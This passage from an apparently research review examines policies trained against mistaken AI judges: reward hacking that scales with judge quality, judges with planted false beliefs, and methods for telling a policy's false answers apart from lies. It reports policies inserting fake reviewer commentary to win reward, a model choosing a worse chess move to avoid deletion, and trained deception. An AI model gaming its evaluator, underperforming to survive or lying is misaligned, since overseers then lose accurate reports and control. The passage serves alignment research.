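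A judge with reversed labels accepts any wrong answer about fruit. If the policy gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 6.4 rewarded falsehoods per step, but these are spread across many different statements, such as a wrong shape for apples and a wrong plant family for cherries. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, each reward made the same short text more likely. Here the rewards would reinforce one another only if the policy learned something the falsehoods have in common, such as saying the opposite of the passage whenever the topic is fruit. Otherwise, it might memorise each falsehood separately, as policies did with the hash-based judge, and answer new fruit questions truthfully. The fruit experiment doesn't show which of these happens, because its strongest examples of false answers on new questions probably came from supervised fine-tuning.

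The strength of the planted belief could matter more than its average suggests. If a policy sharpens the judge's tendencies, as Llama did, a judge that rejects most true answers about fruit could produce a policy that almost never gives them, while a judge that applies the belief inconsistently could have little effect. The "python" experiment, where the policy ignored an error that worked only half the time, is a less direct comparison, because the policy there could always earn the reward by getting the sum right. A judge that believes apples are square rejects the true answer, so even a falsehood it accepts half the time would earn more reward than the truth.

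In Yue and Vance's runs, refusing to answer spread more clearly than any other behaviour. "I don't know" fits every question, earned half a reward and required no false statement. A policy that keeps losing reward for "round" might learn to refuse questions about fruit long before it discovers that "square" is rewarded. This could happen wherever a refusal earns more than a rejected answer. A judge with reversed labels might give a refusal full reward, because "I don't know" is not a true statement about apples. Truthfulness on fruit would then drop sharply even though the policy had said nothing false, so an experimenter needs to count refusals separately from falsehoods.

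## How the size of the model and of the judge changes the result

The 2023 fruit experiment suggested that larger models learn a judge's mistake from a smaller share of errors. It kept the judge at one size, Llama2-7B, while the models being trained ranged from weaker than the judge to stronger. The trend could therefore reflect the trained model's size or its strength relative to the judge. Newer experiments vary the judge as well, though nearly all of them study mistakes that judges already make rather than planted ones.

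### Policy, judge and gap

"Scale" can mean three things in these experiments:

- *The size of the policy.* A larger policy might exploit a judge more, because it is better at working out what earns reward. It might also do so less, because it can earn more reward by being right.
- *The size of the judge.* A larger judge usually makes fewer mistakes and so leaves less to exploit.
- *The gap in ability between them.* If only the gap matters, a strong judge is no safer than a weak one once the policy has improved by the same amount.

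*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares two competing explanations of what determines how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge: the difference in ability between policy and judge (the *gap account*) or the judge's own quality (the *judge account*).

The effects of the judge's quality and of the gap between judge and policy are hard to tell apart because switching to a weaker judge changes both. Separating them requires comparing pairings with similar gaps but different judges, such as a small policy with a medium judge and a medium policy with a large judge.

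### Where the gap account comes from

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that exploitation of an AI judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, but then fell while its reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained commentary written as if by the judge or another reviewer.

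Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, and the policy exploited it sooner. This fits the gap account and the judge account equally well, since the policy was the same and only the judge got worse. They had no run in which the judge stayed stronger than the policy, so their results can't show that it matters which of the two is stronger.

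Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each has a skill rating like those in chess, *G* for the guard and *H* for the opponent, and

probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Only the difference counts in this formula, which looks like the gap account. But *G* and *H* are ratings for one particular game, and general ability raises them at different rates. Between a floor and a ceiling, the model treats each rating as a straight line:

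*G* = *a* + *m* × (guard's general ability)
*H* = *b* + *n* × (opponent's general ability).

If the slopes *m* and *n* are equal, the outcome depends only on the gap in general ability. If *n* is zero, extra ability doesn't help the opponent, so the outcome depends only on the guard's ability.

Engels and colleagues found both kinds of slope. In debates about questions from a truthfulness benchmark, more able judges did better, while more able debaters had about the same rating as weaker ones. In a game where one model hid a malicious function in a program and another looked for it, ability helped the hider more. The gap account and the judge account are thus special cases of one model, and the task determines which fits better. Engels and colleagues prompted their models but did not train them, so their slopes may not apply to a policy that trains against one judge for hundreds of steps.

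### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang trained two small policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters provided the reward, in twelve policy-judge pairings with two to four runs each. Each judge received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a calibrated probability based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes". Training used GRPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

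The judges' mistakes were their own. For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge passed 80% of the starting policy's right answers. At that threshold the judges also passed between 16% and 56% of its wrong ones. The *fooled fraction* measures how much worse this gets:

fooled fraction = (false-positive rate now − rate at the start) / (1 − rate at the start).

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate as before and 1 if it now accepts all of them. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers to about 86%, a fooled fraction of about 0.81.

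The *onset* is the step at which the fooled fraction reaches a chosen level, here 0.3, and stays there for two measurements in a row. The *plateau* is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. *Discrimination* is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | 0.5B policy: discrimination | Onset | Plateau | 1.5B policy: discrimination | Onset | Plateau |
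|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | – | – | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | – | – | – |

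Judges with better discrimination had lower plateaus. The rank correlation over the twelve pairings was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge also had the lower plateau.

Even the best judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted plainly wrong work. In one solution, the policy correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge still gave it a high reward.

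### Two comparisons that go against the gap account

Before any run with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons in which the gap account and the judge account predict different results. The gap here is logit(discrimination) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A larger gap means the judge is further ahead of the policy, so the gap account predicts slower and shallower exploitation.

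The gap was 2.40 with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, and only 1.49 with the 1.5-billion policy and the 7-billion judge. Yet the 3-billion judge's fooled fraction reached 0.5, the level set in advance, after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge, and its plateau was twice as high.

The other comparison came out the same way. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy had a gap of 1.76 with the 1.5-billion judge, and the fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 19 steps. The 1.5-billion policy had a gap of 0.99 with the 3-billion judge and took 37 steps to reach the same fraction.

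A level of 0.5 is slightly awkward because it lies just above the plateau of the 7-billion-parameter judge, so chance strongly affects whether and when a run crosses it. At a level of 0.3, both comparisons still count against the gap account.

These are only two comparisons, and the full set of twelve pairings doesn't establish whether discrimination or the gap is the better predictor. The plateau has a correlation of −0.69 with discrimination and −0.30 with the gap, but the interval for the difference between those correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For onset, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

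With only two policies, the experiment can't easily distinguish an explanation based on the gap from one based on the judge's discrimination. The gap is the judge's discrimination, on the logit scale, minus a number that depends only on the policy. Ranking the seven pairings with the smaller policy by gap therefore gives the same order as ranking them by discrimination, and the same is true of the five pairings with the larger policy. The two explanations can differ only in comparisons across policies, so adding policies would help more than adding judges. The reported intervals are also too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies.

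A judge's discrimination also depends on the policy it scores. All four judges that scored both policies were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the larger policy. The discrimination score used to represent the judge therefore partly reflects the policy's ability.

In one pairing, the judge (Qwen3-0.6B) was smaller than the policy (1.5 billion parameters). This judge gave way no sooner than the 1.5-billion judge and had about the same plateau, so there was no sign that the gap between judge and policy had an effect. But the small judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems itself, almost as many as the policy, and it came from a newer model family. The 1.5-billion judge's plateau was also so close to 1 that a deeper one would have been hard to detect. The situation that Kenton and colleagues describe, in which the judge is clearly weaker than the policy,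 remains almost untested here.

### Was the judge to blame for the lack of progress?

Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the twelve pairings. With weak judges it fell, in the worst case from 33% to 2%. The lack of larger gains could be due to the judges, or the training may have been too short to teach such small models anything.

Wang repeated the training with correct verdicts, in two runs per policy, to check whether the judges had prevented an improvement. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges seem to have prevented an improvement for that policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its failure to improve under the judges is therefore not evidence against them. Its sharp falls in accuracy under weak judges still are, because its accuracy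 hardly changed with correct verdicts.

### Size is a rough guide to a judge's quality

Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy. These differ more than the plateaus for the two sizes of Llama or OLMo. *HARVE* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict. Eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, chose between a good answer and one designed to exploit them. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most types of exploit than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion.

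A larger judge still helps on average. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used judges of different sizes to train 4-billion-parameter policies in creative writing, then used a larger reference judge to rate the policies. When the training judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, policies trained with larger judges got higher ratings, and the gains continued up to 14 billion parameters. When the training judges reasoned first, the gains were less regular, and the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

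The same experiments cast some doubt on whether a judge's quality, measured before training, predicts how well it will train a policy. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the reference judge on a fixed set of stories, yet in seven of eight matched settings the policies they trained reached a lower peak. Wang's measure of discrimination is also taken before training, from the starting policy's answers, and a judge that does well on those may do badly on what the policy writes later. However, creative writing has no true answers to check against, so the peaks depend on the reference judge's preferences.

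### Larger policies with the same judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used the same weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to train Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but that three stronger models unanimously rejected.

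This share began near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's standards, but just as much of their new credit was undeserved as the smaller policies'. A better judge made far more difference than a larger policy. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

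Other experiments disagree about the direction of the effect:

- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger policies exploited a flawed reward less. Even with a better reward and clean data, a 32-billion policy still did so 11.9% of the time.
- In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the 8-billion policy that declined early under a reasoning judge peaked around step 130, compared with step 320 for a 4-billion one. Under judges that did not reason, larger policies simply did better.
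- Wang found that the 3-billion judge gave way slightly later to the larger policy, while the 7-billion judge had almost the same plateau with both.

Policy size may also affect whether a judge's mistakes carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance repeated their main measurements in 446 runs with three smaller models: Phi-4-mini, SmolLM3 and a Granite model. Again, rewarding wrong answers mostly affected only the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the Phi-4-mini policy trained against it 25 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions it accepted them only as often as the others. For SmolLM3, the gap was 25 points on training questions and 3 on new ones. For the Granite model, it was 29 points on training questions and still 17 on new ones, because the model learned a form of reply that it could use on any question.

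Rejections spread less in Phi-4-mini and SmolLM3 than in the larger models. Yue and Vance took right answers that a judge would reject and measured how much more often the policy trained against that judge refused them than a policy trained against another judge did. The difference was 6 points for Phi-4-mini and 5 for SmolLM3. On the same dataset, it averaged about 23 points for the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters under strict judges, although that average covers more pairs of judges.

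This could mean larger policies are better at inferring a rule from scattered verdicts, which would fit the 2023 trend. But the smaller models also came from different families, and family has a large effect here. Llama gave up more of the former-state capitals than Qwen, although the two have almost the same number of parameters.

### Why a planted mistake may scale differently

In Wang's experiments a better judge protects the policy because it makes fewer mistakes. A planted mistake doesn't shrink in this way. If the experimenter reverses the labels on fruit, a larger judge will probably learn the reversal more reliably, and so reject "round" more consistently. A larger judge could then produce more targeted falsehoods, which is the opposite of the trend with natural mistakes. (A false statement in the prompt might work differently, since a more capable judge could be more likely to notice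 that it contradicts the passage.)

Overall discrimination would not reveal the problem. Suppose a tenth of the questions are about fruit, and a judge reverses every verdict on those but is right about everything else. If the policy is equally accurate on both kinds of question, the judge's discrimination is 0.90, higher than that of any judge in the table, even though it rewards only false answers to the fruit questions.

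The fooled fraction doesn't work for such a judge either, because the judge accepts every wrong answer about fruit from the start and the formula divides zero by zero. The fraction measures how acceptable the policy's wrong answers become, whereas the fruit experiment measured how many wrong answers the policy gives. A low plateau for large judges is therefore compatible with the 2023 finding that larger policies target falsehoods more precisely.

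A larger policy's ability is also less useful for earning reward honestly when the judge's mistake is planted. With natural mistakes, a policy that gets better at maths can earn more reward by answering correctly, which may be why larger policies sometimes exploit a judge less. On the fruit questions, where the mistake is planted, a policy that can answer correctly still has to give a different answer to earn reward.

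In reinforcement learning, a larger policy might start learning the judge's false beliefs more slowly. Suppose a small policy accidentally answers 10% of fruit questions wrongly and a large one only 1%. If the judge rewards every wrong answer, 57% of the small policy's groups of eight answers contain at least one rewarded falsehood, compared with 8% of the large policy's. The large policy may then generalise better from the few it produces. The most capable model of 2023 presumably didn't have this problem, because it learned by supervised fine-tuning, so the 2023 trend might weaken or reverse under reinforcement learning.

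### The missing comparison

Testing this would require training current policies of widely varying sizes against a judge with one fixed, planted false belief. Several experiments from 2026 have part of this design. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of up to 32 billion parameters with one judge, but the judge's mistakes were natural, and the policies were Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepts any answer without a box around it, and their policy exploited this from step 150. However, they used only one policy size, and the judge's flaw concerned the format of answers rather than a fact. Yue and Vance set the verdicts on twelve answers by hand, but only for two models of similar size, and the models learned to refuse rather than to say something false.

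Hand-set verdicts would suit the missing experiment well because, if every policy trains on the same list, policy size can vary while the judge's size and ability cannot. The policies should come from one family and train by reinforcement learning, with well under 25% of the verdicts wrong in some runs. The scoring should also account for differences in the policies' reading ability.

Testing five sizes at five error shares, with three runs of each combination, would take 75 runs. The amount of compute would be manageable for small and medium models, since Yue and Vance needed about three hours on a single GPU for a run with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model.

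## Testing whether the model believes its false answer

Truthfulness scores count false answers without distinguishing errors from lies. A policy that calls apples square is lying only if it doesn't believe they are square. Asking the policy what it believes doesn't help much, because training has changed how it answers these questions. The evidence has to come from how the policy behaves in other situations, or from its internal activations.

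### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition of belief that refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if

1. it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

They illustrate this with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if it is not attacked and another point if its action suits its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak signaller that defends is not attacked and gets 2 points, while one that retreats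 is attacked and gets 1. The signaller therefore always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat.

Suppose the signaller is weak. It defends, and the opponent holds back. The opponent would also have held back if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. Both conditions hold, so the opponent falsely believes the signaller is strong.

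The definition gives an odder result for the signaller. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so the second condition fails. It therefore counts as believing neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it has observed its own type. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes the agent's belief in such a case as "unidentifiable from its behavior". A language model that gives the same answer whatever it reads has the same problem.

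### Changing the passage

Hofstätter and colleagues call a belief in this sense an *accepted belief*. They distinguish it from a *stated belief*, which is the model's answer to a direct question, and a *revealed belief*, which its choice in a practical scenario implies. To apply the definition to a language model, they treat a statement in the passage as something the model has observed. The experimenter asks a question, changes the passage to state the opposite, and checks whether the answer changes.

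| Answer when the passage describes apples as round | Answer when it describes them as square | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Round | Square | Honest: stated and accepted beliefs agree |
| Square | Round | Lying: stated and accepted beliefs disagree |
| Round | Round | Behaviour can't settle it |
| Square | Square | Behaviour can't settle it |

The third row fits a policy that knows apples are round and dismisses a silly passage, but it also fits one that has only memorised "round". The policy in the fourth row could have come to believe that apples are square, or it could be repeating a falsehood it was rewarded for.

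The table has no row for an honest mistake because, under the definition, an agent never holds a false belief about something it directly observes. If the passage counts as an observation, a policy that contradicts it can't be honestly mistaken about it. A policy that misread every negation, and so got both passages backwards, would count as a liar.

The team's example of lying comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo after training with the fruit judge. The team gave the model a passage saying that apples have low potassium and asked whether they have high potassium. The model said yes. The team then changed the passage to say that apples have high potassium and asked whether they have low potassium. The model replied, "No, apples are not a good source of potassium." Each time, the model's claim about potassium contradicts the passage it was given, so the example belongs in the second row.

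This example is weaker than it looks. "No" is the correct answer to the second question, and only the rest of the sentence contradicts the passage. The team also changed the question when it changed the passage, so a policy that always claimed whatever level the question mentioned would have made the same two claims, first high and then low. Asking the same question both times would rule out this explanation.

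Hofstätter and colleagues report many cases in which a policy contradicted both versions of a passage, including in models as small as GPT-Neo-1.3B. They had the impression that larger models did this more often, but they did not count the cases because they found accepted beliefs hard to measure in bulk. Their claim that the policies were lying therefore rests on selected examples, unlike their truthfulness scores.

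### When the answer stays the same

If the answer doesn't change with the passage, the team uses practical scenarios instead. For example, a man's doctor has told him to eat more potassium, and the model has to suggest a banana or an apple as a snack. Suggesting the banana shows that the model believes bananas contain more potassium.

The trained GPT-3.5-Turbo called bananas green whether the passage described them as yellow or green. The team then gave it two scenarios, each with a choice between a banana and an apple. The model suggested the apple for a father who wants to paint something with his daughter, who likes fruit and whose favourite colour is yellow. It suggested the banana for an artist who wants to add a splash of yellow to a still life. Choosing the apple suggests that the model believed its false answer, while choosing the banana suggests that it was lying.

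One choice in each of two scenarios is very little evidence. A model that picked at random would give conflicting answers half the time. Some apples are yellow, so a model could choose the apple without any unusual belief about bananas.

The team argued that large models have consistent enough beliefs for scenarios to be informative. They had tested this on 12 propositions with 10 scenarios each. The original GPT-3 scored around 50%, which is chance. Later versions reached up to 80%, and GPT-4 exceeded 90% with techniques such as reasoning before answering. But these models had not been trained with the fruit judge, and that training could easily make a model's choices about fruit less consistent.

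A better approach uses many scenarios to test whether a single belief explains the model's choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for 16 judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields. In one field, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. The model might have to estimate the probability, decide whether to order a test, or accept or refuse a bet.

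For each case, they inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model takes a particular action depends on *z* through

logit P(action) = α + β × logit(*z*),

where α and β belong to the type of decision and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. If the model has no stable belief, no value of *z* will predict its different responses well.

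In the most capable models, *z* inferred from some responses predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often depended on whether the same choice was presented as a bet or in terms of costs. Measuring revealed belief is therefore more reasonable in a current model than it was in GPT-3.5.

Smolin and Wilder also found that for the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. Relying on a stated probability probably wouldn't work for a policy trained by a mistaken judge, because the policy's stated answers about fruit are the ones in doubt. Its choices in a few dozen scenarios would be more useful, and it would also be informative if no single *z* fit those choices well.

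### A policy that says the opposite

If the fruit policies learned to say the opposite of the passage, they automatically fall in the "lying" row, even though saying the opposite may be a fairly mechanical habit.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses models trained to answer wrongly whenever a certain trigger appears. Such a model might know that its answer is false, or training might have led it to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right, as in a game where everyone has agreed to say the opposite. With the fruit judge, the trigger would be the topic of fruit.

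Scenarios can also fail to distinguish a habit from a belief. If the policy has learned to get everything about fruit wrong, it will choose the wrong fruit for a painting, which will look like a sincere false belief. The table below compares three policies that might all call bananas green. Its predictions are original analysis, not experimental results.

| Test | Lies only when asked directly | Gets everything about fruit wrong | Believes bananas are green |
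|---|---|---|---|
| Passage describes bananas as yellow. What colour are they? | Not yellow | Not yellow | Green |
| Passage describes bananas as green. What colour are they? | Not green | Not green | Green |
| A painting needs something green: lime, banana or strawberry? | Lime | Banana or strawberry | Lime or banana |
| Internal reading of "Bananas are yellow" | True | True | False |

The third test works because it includes a wrong option that the false belief doesn't support. A policy that believes bananas are green has no reason to choose the strawberry. A choice between only two fruits, as in the 2023 scenarios, can't distinguish these two policies.

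### Asking without the pressure

Another approach is to find a situation in which the model has no reason to say anything false, and treat its answer there as its belief. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used this approach in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a research training programme. They proceeded in steps:

1. Ask a question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief.
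2. Ask again under pressure, for instance with a role to play or a threat.
3. If the answers conflict, challenge the model with a question such as "Are you sure?" and see whether it stands by the second answer.

In one setting, the model solved a chess problem when told it was a strong player. When told playing too well would lead to its deletion, it chose a worse move and gave the same move again when asked to reconsider.

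Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings from eight families of models. They had GPT-5 check the labels using the correct answers and other background information, and about 25% of the labels changed. In many of the apparent lies, a model seemed to give in to a user's opinion. Some were probably random variation, since adding a hint also made models switch to answers that the hint didn't favour. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a lie, and anyone using this method on a fruit policy should sample each answer several times.

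They used the labelled examples to train Google's Gemma 3 models as lie detectors, which read a conversation and predict whether the model in it lied. On the kinds of lie included in training, the detectors' score rose from 0.60 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On other kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a Gemma model without this training. A detector trained on role-play or chess is therefore unlikely to work reliably on falsehoods about fruit.

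One explanation Smith and colleagues give is that the context may change what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was not a lie, even though it contradicted what Gemini would normally say.

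A neutral prompt is harder to find for a policy trained by a mistaken judge. In the chess example, the pressure is in the prompt, so the experimenter can delete it. The fruit judge's influence is in the policy's weights, and the topic itself triggers it. A small change to a question about apples still leaves it a question about apples. Asking a copy of the model from before training would show only what the model believed then.

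In the fruit experiment, the prompt closest to neutral contained two true examples, and it more than tripled the truthfulness of one Llama2-7B policy. Yue and Vance similarly recovered correct answers by blocking "I don't know". Both results show that training had not erased the truth. They don't show that the model believed the truth while it was giving the false answer, because the changed prompt could also have changed the belief.

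Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, list three grounds for saying that a model believes something, any one of which is enough:

- The context contains clear evidence for it.
- The model says it once the experimenter removes an incentive to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in some part of its training without taking it to be true.

By the first criterion, any policy that reads "Apples are round" believes it. The third criterion also favours "round", because of the model's original training. Training with a reversed judge doesn't supply a competing belief, since a policy can earn full reward without believing that apples are square. A judge that consistently rewards one false claim and its consequences comes closer to supplying one. But even then the policy could earn the reward by predicting the judge's verdicts, so we can't tell from the reward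 alone which belief the policy has.

### Reading the activations

A probe offers evidence of what the model believes that doesn't depend on what the model outputs. The experimenter fits the probe to the model's activations on statements known to be true or false, then applies it to the activations on the statement being tested.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) used a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after reinforcement learning that rewarded false answers. The model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. It earned a reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, but earned one for "underivable" only if it also correctly listed everything that could be derived.

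When the second reward was too low, the model nearly stopped answering "underivable". But on the puzzles with shorter proofs, a linear probe fitted before this training could still recover the correct answer from the model's activations. The changed-passage test would have been useless here, because the model gave the same answer to both kinds of puzzle. The probe shows that the model still had the relevant information, although a model can have information without using it.

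This is probably the closest evidence to a mistaken judge, since the model discovered the rewarded falsehood through reinforcement learning. However, the reward was wrong about a kind of logical claim rather than a fact such as the shape of apples. The model also had to work out each answer from the puzzle, whereas it could store a false belief about apples in its weights.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes can detect a lie when the text contains no clue. They used two models that denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with a score of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. They had trained the probe mainly on a different kind of falsehood, where a model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation.

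A probe can also pick up something other than belief. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five open models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes could tell the two copies apart almost perfectly in four of the models. But fine-tuning on either kind of answer left a strong trace in the activations, which a probe could detect from the first layer. The performance of the supposed dishonesty direction also fell to near chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions.

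If a probe is trained to distinguish a policy trained by the fruit judge from one trained by the clean judge, its success is therefore not evidence of lying. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided this problem by fitting their probe before training the policy. However, fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth, so a probe fitted beforehand may give wrong results on the trained model. The safest option is to use both this earlier probe and one refitted on the trained model with unrelated true and false statements, and to reword the test statements.

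### When behaviour and activations disagree

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined probes with tests of behaviour. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical characters who would have endorsed claims now known to be false. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The researchers wrote such a claim into the conversation as the model's own answer, objected that many experts disagree, and checked whether the model defended it. In a separate test, they checked whether the model used the claim to answer a further question.

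They compared ordinary fine-tuning on a character's answers with a more intensive method, which also trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on reflections it wrote in character. A third model, which was trained on bad medical advice and became broadly misaligned as a result, was tested on a different set of false claims. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

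| Training | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it | Rise in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's answers only | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Intensive character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model sound like Darwin without much affecting what it treated as true. This suggests that a fruit policy trained on a judge's accepted answers might also keep its original beliefs. The other two models defended their false claims about equally often, although the probe's score rose more than twice as much in one as in the other. How often a model defends a claim is therefore a poor measure of how much its internal representation has changed.

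The two kinds of evidence agreed somewhat on individual statements. Models with ordinary fine-tuning defended a claim about 7% of the time when its probe score was low and 27% of the time when it was high. This relationship is weak, so neither measure can replace the other.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a more direct conflict between measures. Their models still preferred the true answer in multiple-choice questions, but as the training answers became more absurd, a truth probe became worse at distinguishing the kind of wrong answer the models were trained to give from the truth. Calling these models liars gives more weight to their choices than to their activations, and the definitions above don't justify doing so.

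In another experiment, they trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events, using two sets of training answers. They had instructed the model that wrote the first set to assert each falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second set, they had given it a coherent account of a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training. Both sets taught Qwen3.6-27B to state the falsehoods, so a test of stated belief could not distinguish the results.

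According to the probe, most models trained on answers from the coherent account represented the false version as more true than the real one. Models trained on the instructed answers tended to keep more of their original belief. The more of it a model kept, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

These were supervised experiments without a judge. Their results still fit the earlier suggestion that a policy is more likely to believe its false answers if the judge holds one specific false belief than if the judge's labels are reversed. Training one policy with each kind of judge and applying the same probe to both would test this.

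## Testing whether the false answer is meant to satisfy the judge

Suppose the belief tests agree that a policy calls apples square but believes they are round. The answer is then a lie, but deception also requires an intention. The policy might say "square" to get the judge's approval, or out of a habit left over from training. Either way, the policy gives the same answers as long as the judge stays the same, so testing for the intention requires changing something about the judge and observing what the policy does.

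### Three conditions for deception

According to Sahbane and colleagues, an agent deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. The agent intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target has a false belief about the proposition.
3. The agent does not believe the proposition.

To test whether an agent intended to cause an outcome, we imagine that the outcome was certain to happen anyway. If the agent would then be content with a different policy, the outcome was its reason for acting, so the agent intended to cause it.

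In their war game, the signaller, strong nine times out of ten, always defends. The honest alternative is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. With 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for an action that suits its type, the signaller's average scores are:

| | Always defend | Defend if strong, retreat if weak |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent attacks after a retreat | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Opponent is certain to hold back | 2.9 | 3.0 |

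If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would score higher by honestly retreating, because it would be safe and collect the extra point. The signaller's reason for always defending is therefore to prevent an attack. When the signaller is weak, the opponent also falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

The third condition holds because, under the behavioural definition of belief, the signaller has no belief about its own type. This condition is weaker than the requirement for lying. A policy that calls apples square whatever the passage says would also meet it, even if training had in some other sense convinced the policy that apples are square.

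### Approval as the reason for an answer

The same test applies to the apple judge, which gives "square" a reward of 1 and "round" a reward of 0. If the judge were certain to accept any answer, "round" would also earn 1, and a policy that pursues only reward would have no reason to prefer "square". Such a policy therefore says "square" to get the judge's approval.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, extend the test to agents with several reasons and to outcomes that matter only in some situations. They take the agent's policy and an alternative, and hold certain outcomes fixed at the values they would have under the agent's policy. The agent intended those outcomes if

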